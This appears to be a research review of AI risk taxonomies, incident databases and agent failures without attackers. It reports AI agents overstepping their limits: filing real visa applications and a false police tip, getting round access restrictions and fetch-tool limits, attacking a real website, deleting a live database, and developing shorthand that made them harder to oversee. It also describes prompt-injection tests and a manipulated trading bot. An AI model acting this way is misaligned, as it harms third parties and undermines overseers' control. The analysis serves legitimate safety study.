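The ranking also depends on whether one counts documents or entries. Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers, appears in four times as many documents as multi-agent risks but accounts for a third as many entries. A single long report can add dozens of entries on a subject that no other document covers. The share of documents is the better measure of how widely a risk is recognised, because the share of entries mostly reflects how finely a few writers divided it.

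### The arrival of multi-agent risks

Slattery and colleagues' original 2024 taxonomy had no category for multi-agent risks. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues published a long report on these risks, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Slattery and colleagues added multi-agent risks as a 24th subdomain when they revised their preprint on 10 April 2025.

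The new subdomain's description relies heavily on the report by Hammond and colleagues, including for its division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Best-fit synthesis calls for a new category when risks don't fit the existing ones, so the report was almost certainly the main reason for adding the subdomain. It entered the repository through the consultation with experts. Because it covers only one subdomain, the team might have left it out under a strict reading of the rule against works on a single type of risk.

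In April 2025, only three of the 65 documents were marked as covering multi-agent risks, all of them among the 22 added after the original 43. The 7% in the journal version corresponds to five of 74 documents, so if the team did not re-sort the older ones, two of the latest nine cover the subdomain. These numbers are tiny, and the order in which documents were added is only a rough guide to their age, since several of the latest nine came out in 2023 or 2024. Still, the pattern suggests that multi-agent risks are getting more attention.

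Multi-agent risks are absent from the original 43 frameworks partly because of how Slattery and colleagues labelled risks. They put each risk only in the subdomain that fit best, even if it also belonged in another, so a framework could discuss an interaction between systems without adding to the count for multi-agent risks. Critch and Russell's *TASRA*, one of the 43, discusses the flash crash of 2010 but is not marked as covering multi-agent risks.

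### A test against thousands of jobs

A hazard missing from every published list will also be missing from a collection of those lists. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* starts from people's work instead. The project sorted 8,356 generated scenarios, along with some real cases, into 15 categories of risk from AI agents at work. The researchers, from King's College London, Nokia Bell Labs and two other universities, took 2,078 computer-based tasks from an American government database of occupations. For each task, they had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, write up to five scenarios in which an agent causes harm. The model also labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent replaced or assisted a worker.

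The researchers then looked for their 15 categories in ten existing classifications, including *TASRA*, Shelby and colleagues' list of harms and the MIT taxonomy. They recorded a full match, a partial match or no match for each. Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten, and physical risks in seven. Erroneous actions by agents, such as misreading a situation or giving bad advice, had a full match in only two. Manipulative behaviour by agents also had only two full matches, in the MIT taxonomy and in Hammond and colleagues' report. The other eight classifications either treated deception as something people do with AI or did not mention it.

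Two categories, operational failures and strategic failures, had no full match in any of the classifications. Eight classifications left out operational failures entirely, and seven left out strategic failures entirely.

This is a gap in the ten lists compared here, none of which is a general standard for enterprise risk. It would probably shrink if the comparison included lists written for companies. Banks, for example, already record operational losses. A company that adds AI to its ordinary risk register therefore has a category for an agent that halts a warehouse, but a company that builds a separate register from the AI literature may not have one.

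The gaps found also depend on which taxonomy is the baseline. The researchers measured ten other taxonomies against their own categories, so theirs was guaranteed full coverage. If they had used the MIT subdomains instead, their own taxonomy would have shown gaps, because none of its 15 main categories is specifically about interactions between AI systems or about AI welfare.

### One domain for half the cases

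The researchers also asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each under three systems: the new taxonomy, a 12-category taxonomy of generative AI risks, and the seven MIT domains. Workers could also answer "no good fit". This produced 130 choices for each system.

Under the MIT taxonomy, 52% of the choices, or about 68, went to "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which the researchers call a catch-all domain. A family doctor who classified a case about a wrong prescription commented that the MIT taxonomy brought out the technical failure but not the danger to the patient.

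Workers rarely chose "no good fit" under any of the three taxonomies. They found a category in 127 of 130 choices (97.7%) under the new taxonomy, 126 (96.9%) under MIT's and 125 (96.2%) under the one for generative AI. But about half of the categories chosen under MIT's taxonomy were the same, so a check for missing categories would not have shown that it separated the cases poorly.

Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because seven categories will each hold more cases than 15 would, and scenarios about malfunctioning agents naturally belong under system failures. The workers also used an older version with 23 subdomains. The result is a fair warning against using the seven domains alone to sort incidents involving agents. It is much weaker evidence about the subdomains, which divide the same domain into more specific risks.

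The evidence that the new taxonomy is better is fairly weak. Workers rated its ease of use at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 5.46 for the generative AI taxonomy. In direct comparisons, they preferred the new taxonomy 54 times and the generative AI taxonomy 30 times, with 46 ties. The researchers left the MIT taxonomy out of these comparisons because so many cases had ended up in one domain. Their main test of the ratings also treated the 130 answers as independent, although each person gave five, which tends to make a small difference look more certain than it is.

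### The slow loss of skills

Capability erosion, the researchers' term for the gradual loss of workers' skills, was the second-largest group, with 1,782 scenarios (21.3%), behind erroneous actions (30.6%). In 97% of these scenarios, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. Most of the capability erosion scenarios (1,420) involved the loss of judgement and oversight, as workers stopped questioning or checking what the agent produced.

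The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in 1983 that the more reliable an automatic system is, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. The researchers think AI agents may speed up this loss of practice, because an agent that suggests the next step takes over some of the worker's judgement as well as the routine work.

Capability erosion is easy to overlook even when a list includes it. GPT-4o mini rated 79% of the capability erosion scenarios as "limited" in severity and almost none as critical, whereas it rated 88% of the erroneous actions as high or critical. A register that kept only severe risks would therefore omit most of the erosion scenarios. An insurance clerk who approves an AI agent's recommendations for five years may lose the ability to spot a bad one, but no single approval would look like an incident.

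The MIT taxonomy has two categories that cover the problem. "Overreliance and unsafe use" appears in 32% of the 65 documents, and "loss of human agency and autonomy", whose description includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", appears in 33%. The Causal Taxonomy handles the problem less well. In the April 2025 data, 45% of the risks about lost agency had "other" as their cause. That option mixes risks that arise between a person and an AI system with risks whose cause the original writers left unclear.

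The percentages from the scenarios describe what one language model wrote in response to a particular prompt. As the researchers acknowledge, none of them measure how often these things happen at work. The prompt included an instruction to consider how people interact with agents, so it is unsurprising that many scenarios were about that.

The model also wrote only eight scenarios about manipulative behaviour and none about geopolitical and security risks, a category that the researchers had to construct from reported incidents. It may have repeated familiar worries more than it produced new ones. A second language model gave the scenarios an average of 1.8 out of 5 for originality, while workers gave them about 3.

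Forty-five workers found the scenarios plausible, rating them 4.03 out of 5 on average. But each rated only ten scenarios from their own job, and there were ten jobs, so together they saw 100 of the 8,356 scenarios. Their ratings are good evidence that a list of workplace risks should include skill loss and bad advice, but they cannot establish that skill loss makes up a fifth of the risk.

### Coverage in laws and policies

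The language-model mapping described earlier, published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, applies the same subdomains to about 1,000 governance documents from AGORA, CSET's collection of AI laws and policies. The five least-covered subdomains were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. The best-covered were attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency.

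AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both the policy documents on AI and the research frameworks. Concentration of power, however, appears in 41% of the 65 frameworks, environmental harm in 38% and the devaluation of human effort in 35%. Researchers regularly name these three risks, but policymakers have done relatively little with them in AI documents, so adding them to another risk list would not help much.

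Attacks on AI systems appear in 37% of the frameworks, slightly fewer than environmental harm, but are the risk that governance documents cover most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that a topic may get more coverage when it is mature in policy debates, has technical or legal tools available, and fits easily into existing regulatory concepts. Security has all three advantages. Lawmakers may also address risks such as pollution in general environmental law, which a collection of AI documents would not include.

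The mapping has serious biases. Most of the documents are in English and from the US federal government, and many are proposals that never became law. Texts from elsewhere, such as the EU code of practice, which mentions collusion between AI systems, have little effect on the totals. The language model also tended to mark a risk as covered when a document only contained governance language. This error could distort the ranking by inflating some subdomains more than others, and it makes the high rank of governance failure especially doubtful. It is unlikely to explain why so few documents cover multi-agent risks, though, because it overstates coverage.

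### What a low count can mean

"Unequal performance across groups" is among the least common subdomains in the repository, at 17% of documents, but fairness is not a neglected subject, since the neighbouring subdomain, unfair discrimination, is the most common. Many frameworks probably describe the two together, and a coder who has to choose one will often choose the broader. One person coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would make the same choices. A low count may therefore reflect only how risks were sorted between similar subdomains.

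The scope of the source documents also affects how often multi-agent risks appear. Of the 74 documents, 13 are about large language models and ten are about generative AI. Such documents often deal with what a single model produces, so it is unsurprising that they omit multi-agent risks. A fairer figure would be the share of documents on agents or on AI in general that mention these risks, but Slattery and colleagues do not report it. They also exclude most specialist work, so a risk could have a large literature of its own and still appear in almost none of the documents.

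Some risks have low counts because many writers consider them unimportant or too speculative. AI welfare is the most likely example, since it matters only if AI systems can have experiences that are good or bad for them. Slattery and colleagues think it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out such experiences. Someone who already confidently rules them out will think 3% is about right, and we can't tell from the count which view is correct.

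Novelty is the most convincing explanation for the low coverage of multi-agent risks. The main report on them appeared in 2025, all but five of the 74 documents date from after 2020, and the share of documents that mention them has been rising from a very low base. But a new risk can also be neglected. If companies connect their agents to one another faster than researchers revise their lists, the people in charge of those agents will use lists that omit the risks of those interactions.

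To show that a risk is neglected, a researcher would also need to know how likely and how severe it is, which the repository does not record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes experts' views on severity separately. A strong candidate for neglect would be a risk that experts rate as severe and that few frameworks mention, even though it falls within the scope of most of them. The researcher would still need to check whether another profession already deals with it under a different name.

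## What can incident databases show about the gaps?

The MIT repository collects risks that somebody has described, whether or not they have caused harm. Incident databases record events, so they are the natural place to check whether agents acting unprompted, or AI systems interacting with one another, cause harm in practice. Three large databases are public, and each defines an incident differently.

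### Three databases, three definitions

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a news article or court filing. An editor then asks five questions:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
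2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if not the exact model?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did somebody suffer harm or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to attack fails the first question, so editors file it as an "issue".

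The AIAAIC repository covers "AI, algorithmic and automation" incidents and controversies. Its definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, includes only sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises that have come to public attention. The harm can be potential rather than actual.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process:

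1. A news service groups articles into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label the individual articles too, and the most common label prevails.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected.
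5. The same model merges the event with an existing record if the two seem to match.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, counted the records in the first two databases on 17 June 2026. The monitor's total comes from a copy of the OECD site that includes an event from mid-September.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
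| Harm required | Actual or near harm | Actual or potential harm | Actual harm for an incident, plausible harm for a hazard |
| Source of records | Submissions and editors' research | Public reports and submissions | News articles chosen by language models |
| Classification | Three taxonomies from outside groups | Nine types of harm, in a taxonomy by its own team | Type of harm, severity and other details, added by a language model |
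| Records in 2026 | 1,505 | 2,249 | About 17,048 incidents and hazards |

The OECD's much larger total includes hazards, and an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate record. The difference in totals therefore doesn't mean that the other two miss nine events out of ten.

The definitions also affect which hazards a reader can find. One OECD record from September 2026 is about a study by the startup Emergence, in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand, which made them harder for people to oversee. This hazard comes from interactions between AI systems. Atherton and McGregor's rules would normally exclude it from the incident collection because nobody outside the simulation came close to being harmed.

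### Several taxonomies, none complete

When the AI Incident Database published its first taxonomy, McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, explained that the project would host several, since it does not offer "one canonical source of truth" about incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now has three:

- The taxonomy from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, covers the harm, including the sector where it happened and whether it fell on people because of a trait such as race.
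- Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) covers what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically.
- The MIT taxonomy covers the cause and the risk domain.

The taxonomies used to label an incident can complement one another. A reader who learns little from the MIT label for the Replit deletion, "lack of capability or robustness", could look up the technical failure under GMF if someone had filled it in.

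Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies has been applied to the full database. Georgetown students classified every record for CSET in 2021, but the database has grown quickly since then. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and by the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1618. The outside groups that contribute the taxonomies are responsible for them but have no obligation to classify new incidents. GMF is also hard to apply because news reports often don't explain the technical fault, so its coders mark each label as "known" or "potential".

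### How a hazard can look absent

The labels on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page have fallen behind the database's records. In July 2026, the page gave totals for 988 classified incidents, roughly two-thirds of the number of records in the database a month earlier. The domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations had 261 of these incidents. Within that domain, 253 incidents (97%) were in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", while misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, opaque models and AI welfare had eight combined.

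The page doesn't show that AI systems hardly ever act against people's wishes, or that they never cause trouble by interacting. A reader could easily conclude both, along with the idea that AI systems often malfunction.

The page has no category for interactions between AI agents. Its list ends at subdomain 7.5, AI welfare and rights, and its introduction mentions 23 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues added a 24th, multi-agent risks, on 10 April 2025. Four days later, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, announced the tool that produced the page's labels, so he had probably built it around the older list. An interaction that harmed someone would have to go under another heading, so readers can't tell from the page how many such incidents there have been.

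Some records seem to involve several systems or several users of one system. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists a case in which someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. Another case concerns pricing software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. Atherton groups the first with agentic systems and cybersecurity, and the second with economic harms. Both groupings are sensible, but neither would help a reader find incidents that involve interactions between systems or users.

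The page has a category for AI that pursues its own goals, but the broader category beside it includes unprompted actions such as the Replit deletion. Without reading the 253 records, nobody can tell how many describe an agent exceeding its instructions and how many describe other failures, such as a delivery robot not detecting a glass wall.

### Newer labels from the MIT tracker

Mylius's tool has grown into the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies the same taxonomy to the same database. The tracker covered 1,600 incidents by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so its labels are far more complete than those on the database's own page.

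The largest domain in the tracker is malicious actors, followed by system safety, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents were intentional. The latest pages give the order but not exact shares. An earlier version, the Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, put the two domains at 35% and 22%, while the database's page puts them much closer, at 29% and 26%. Newer records probably explain most of the difference, because the share of incidents involving fraud and scams grew every year from 2021 to 2025.

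Over the same period, the share for "lack of capability or robustness" fell, but AI systems didn't necessarily malfunction less often. If a database has 50 malfunctions among 100 incidents one year and 50 among 200 the next, their share halves although their number stays the same.

The tracker uses all 24 subdomains, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* reported that the overwhelming majority of system-safety incidents still fell under "lack of capability or robustness". Adding the missing category was not enough to separate the cases. One reason may be that the language model can assign each incident only one subdomain. If two agents misread each other's messages and get an order wrong, "multi-agent risks" and "lack of capability" both fit, but the tracker counts only one.

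The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well language models classify incidents. Two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on final labels, which the team compared with labels from eight models. On domains and causes, several models matched the final labels at least as often as the experts had matched each other. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the experts' level of agreement did so by about one incident in ten. The models did worst on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the team rewrote its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level of agreement on every scale.

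The human standard was not very high, since the experts' agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used to measure the improvement. The results are still encouraging for the broad domains. However, only two of the ten incidents came from the system-safety domain, which has six subdomains, so the test could not establish whether a model recognises the categories that matter most here, such as multi-agent risks and misaligned goals.

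### Expected risks and recorded harms

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared incident records with what developers and researchers expect to go wrong. They found 37,401 mentions of risks in about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers post with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For researchers' expectations, they used 967 risks from an early version of the MIT repository, and for actual harms, the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven MIT domains. The researchers' figure in the table's first row is what remains after subtracting the other five.

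| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system safety | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

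Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for misuse and misinformation. This seems fair for developers, who mentioned misuse in only 4% of cases. It is less convincing for researchers, because a list of risks needs to name fraud only once, while a database gains a record for each scam that editors accept, so the two percentages would differ even if the researchers' list were perfect. The developers' figures are also questionable, because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others and the comparison counted the copies.

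AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of the recorded harms, although nearly half the frameworks in the MIT repository mention it. The share is low partly because the incidents date from before coding agents like Replit's were widely used. It may also be low because the classifier tends to assign such incidents to a broader, related category.

### Six agent incidents in common

If two databases were both close to complete, they would contain mostly the same events. Wang and colleagues tested this with incidents that had the word "agent" in their titles. They found 20 in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, and only six appeared in both. The overlap is the number of shared incidents divided by the number of distinct ones:

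6 / (20 + 16 − 6) = 6 / 30 = 20%.

Anyone who used only one of the databases would have missed at least ten of the 30.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If the two databases had found incidents independently, the total number would be about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53, so 23 would be in neither. Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, and its assumptions are doubtful here. Both databases depend on the same news coverage, which makes the estimate too low. But an event might be in both databases and have "agent" in only one title, which would make the estimate too high.

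Relevant records are also hard to find within a database. Wang and colleagues searched by product name, tag and title, and found 695 incidents for a study of how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. They then checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search would have missed nearly 230 relevant incidents in total, about a quarter of all the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the search probably missed few kinds of failure.

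### Harms that leave no record

Some harms never become events. The gradual loss of workers' skills, for example, has no date, so it fails the AI Incident Database's first question. Atherton and McGregor treat studies of such patterns as issues unless the studies identify particular events. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's severity scale doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. This helps explain why the tracker's older figures show at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, while 18% of the risks researchers described were of this kind. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' attention to slow harms as forward-looking, but there would also be few records if the researchers had been too pessimistic.

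Other harms are sudden but stay private. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that databases built from news reports favour dramatic events covered in English, and that failed attacks mostly go unreported. Editors' interests also affect what gets recorded. Of the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, compared with 11 in Atherton's whole group for agentic systems and cybersecurity. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. This improved the record of Kosovo, but it doesn't show whether deepfakes are more common there than in Albania.

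Near misses are scarce even in databases that accept them. In an early set of 100 records that the AI Incident Database published with CSET's labels, 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. An agent that tries to delete a live database and is stopped by its own permission controls would probably go unrecorded too, although the attempt reveals the hazard as clearly as a successful deletion. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely used equivalent.

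Harms without a single responsible system are the hardest to record in incident databases. CSET's test, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page uses, requires a direct link between an AI system and the harm to someone. Suppose five employers use different hiring models, and all five reject the same qualified applicant. She would still have no job if any one model were removed, so none of them meets the requirement that the harm would not have happened without it. An editor could treat the five together as one "sociotechnical arrangement", which Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system allows, but would first have to know about all five rejections. The OECD's definition fits this case better because it covers several systems acting together, but the OECD's monitor still depends on a journalist connecting the rejections.

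### What a count can support

One well-documented record proves that a kind of event can happen, and a set of distinct records gives a minimum number. Going further requires information that the databases don't have. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write as

*N* = *E* × *h* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of recorded incidents, *E* is exposure (how often people or systems are in a position to suffer the harm), *h* is the rate of harm per exposure and *p* is the share of harms that somebody records. If *N* doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more popular or more newsworthy.

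Their SORT framework separates these by making the analyst specify a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. The analyst asks, "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?", then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares the trends. Recording bias cancels out in this comparison only if it stays constant, so a change such as a new interest in Kosovo would still distort the result.

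Mengesha and colleagues try this on American users who turn to chatbots for support about suicide or self-harm. They ask in how many conversations the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. The raw records greatly overstated the number of individual cases. A search of the OECD monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

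They therefore estimated the totals from surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (*E*) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (*E* × *h*) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share (*h*) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose while the risk in each one fell, a pattern that Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". Someone who had only the incident counts would have seen a growing danger but not the improvement. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does, which may be badly wrong for companion apps popular with teenagers. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they estimate a probability of only 59% that the pattern is "mitigating".

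The same method can't yet tell us much about unprompted actions by agents. A suitable question would be how many of the companies that let a coding agent change live databases lose data each year to a deletion nobody asked for. The Replit case means the answer for 2025 is at least one. But the incident databases don't record how many companies give agents this access, so even a hundred more cases would not establish a rate. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts in this position to ask experts for a plausible range, and to give no estimate if the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom.

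Even the minimum number of incidents involving interactions between systems is uncertain until somebody reads through the records currently filed under various other categories. SORT can't replace that reading, because the analyst has to name a risk event before counting it. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their framework will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

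## Where do harmful actions by AI agents belong when no attacker is involved?

In May 2026 a Claude model was assigned to fill in a practice version of a government form but instead filed a visa application with the US State Department. Nineteen more applications followed in August. Cross reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) that the practice environments had failed to load and the agents then submitted incomplete applications to the live site. Nobody had processed the applications when reviewers found the activity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

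The AI company Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed the filings in October. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorts its models' unintended actions into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
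- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than some earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It published the account under the label "Alignment", the field that studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users want.

The visa filings belong to the second group, and so does a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model used the tip form to send the police an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting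 anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The police department said it had flagged the tip as spam and had not investigated it.

### The visa forms on six lists

The table applies each profession's entry condition to the visa filings.

| Field | Entry condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | An attacker, except for some agentic entries | Arguable | Nobody attacked the model, but OWASP's list for agents accepts harmful behaviour without an attacker |
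| Privacy | Information about an identifiable person, or an intrusion on someone | Arguable | It depends on whose details the model entered |
| Reliability | A departure from correct service | Met | The model was supposed to use a practice form |
| Fairness | Usually, one group fares worse than another | Fails | No group lost more than any other |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm on a very large scale | Fails | The harm was 20 unprocessed forms |
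| Enterprise risk | A possible effect on the organisation | Met | Anthropic had to change its tests and answer to the government |

A second argument for classing the case under security is that the State Department could regard the agent as the attacker. The agent was an outsider that sent false applications to the department's website, and Cross reports that the White House responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents and cooperate with law enforcement. A conventional threat model fits badly, though, because it describes what the attacker wants, and the agent had no use for a visa.

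The privacy condition requires an identifiable person, so a form filled with invented details would not meet it, though one containing a real person's name or passport number would. The police tip comes closer to a privacy harm, because a false sighting could lead detectives to somebody who happened to live nearby.

Reliability gives the clearest result. Under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards without a malfunction, the triggering condition would be that the practice environment failed to load. The functional insufficiency would be that the model did not stop when its practice form was missing. The police tip is harder to classify because the model's instructions asked for example tasks and allowed forms. One could argue that the model met its specification and that the people who wrote the specification made the mistake.

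A catastrophic-risk specialist might still study the filings as an early sign of loss of control. But Anthropic had not lost control as the EU code defines it, since it could still direct the model or shut it down, and it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

At least two lists have a category that covers the visa case, so it is not strictly a gap. But those categories, "service failure" and "reputational loss", are broad. Both leave out that the agent met an obstacle and found another way to finish the task, which an engineer would need to know to prevent a repeat.

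### Emergent behaviour and misalignment

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from a model's training, its situation or its interaction with other systems. The visa filings fit this description because nobody asked for them, and they resulted from training agents to complete tasks and from the practice site being missing. Developers can't simply train this persistence away, because it is also what makes an agent find a second source for a weather forecast when the first is offline.

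Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as writing that the agents were "acting on their own", which could mean that nobody told them to file the forms or that they had aims of their own. In a set of case studies on its alignment blog, Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" only for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. The visa filings do not appear to qualify, because the model was trying to do its assigned job in the wrong place. The MIT taxonomy's category for AI that pursues its own goals would probably exclude them too, which leaves its category for "lack of capability or robustness".

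Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity tests produced more serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that released products have.

Whether an event counts as having an attacker can depend on who classifies it. The company's security team could easily classify the attacks on its website, since they came from an outsider. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI would exclude them, because the AI system was the source of the attacks, not their target.

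The scope of "misaligned" also varies within a single company. Anthropic applied it to these incidents, although the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop the task. The narrower definition from the alignment blog would not obviously cover these models, which were following instructions too eagerly, so a company that sorted its logs by that definition might put the incidents in another category.

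Each of these incidents involved only one agent, so behaviour that nobody specified can arise without several systems interacting. In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found a single instance of Claude in every case and no attempt to coordinate with others.

### Ninety-two failures without an attacker

The Agent Incident Registry is the best collection for seeing how varied such failures are, because it records whether anyone supplied a malicious trigger. A handful of incidents from one company's tests is too few to show that variety. The registry, which Kumar and colleagues compiled and matched to OWASP's list, has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026, a month before Anthropic disclosed the visa filings.

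| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure, where somebody reports a flaw or threat in a product | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Harm counts as "realised" only if a real party suffered a consequence. This was true of 95% of the failures without an attacker and 1% of the responsible disclosures.

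Those percentages partly reflect how flaws and accidents get recorded, so they do not show that accidents are 95 times as dangerous as security flaws. Researchers report flaws to prevent harm, and a flaw reported before anyone exploits it creates a record without harm. Accidents tend to become public because somebody lost something, while near misses mostly go unrecorded.

The 92 records also cover more than AI agents in the usual sense. The registry's breakdowns imply that 44 of them concern autonomous machines without generative AI. In another ten, the agent did not act itself, for instance because a person acted on its output. That leaves 38 failures in which a generative system acted without an attacker, and 34 of them caused harm. These cases show that the problem is real and has taken many forms, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish, but they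 are a small sample for drawing more precise conclusions.

Kumar and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading their counts as failure rates, because they have no figures for how many agents companies use or how often those agents run. Their results also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved realised harm. That share rises to 31% without the largest single source, an independent research site, and to 40% without the ten largest.

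The raw harm rates are also misleading as evidence against autonomy. In the same 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. Most of the assistants' records are responsible disclosures, which rarely involve harm, while more than half of the autonomous systems' records are real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosures, the shares ranged from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42% and fully autonomous systems at 45%.

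One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked them while able to see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree. The team also discloses that its employer sells security products for agents. Such a company benefits if existing tests look inadequate, and this conflict of interest could affect which events the team collected and how it labelled them. But each record links to a public source with a supporting quotation, so readers can check individual cases.

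### Tests that assume an attacker

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to examine InjecAgent, a set of test cases from 2024 for AI agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to operate with 62 attacks:

17 × 62 = 1,054 cases.

In each of the 1,054 test cases, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the text that a tool returns, and the test measures whether the agent obeys it. An agent could therefore pass every case and still delete a live database during a cleanup task.

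The comparison also looked at "surfaces", the registry's term for the kinds of system in which something went wrong. There are 12, including coding agents, browser agents, consumer chatbots and memory stores. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them:

| Surface | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 434 |
| Browser agent | 434 |
| Coding agent | 186 |
| The other nine | 0 |

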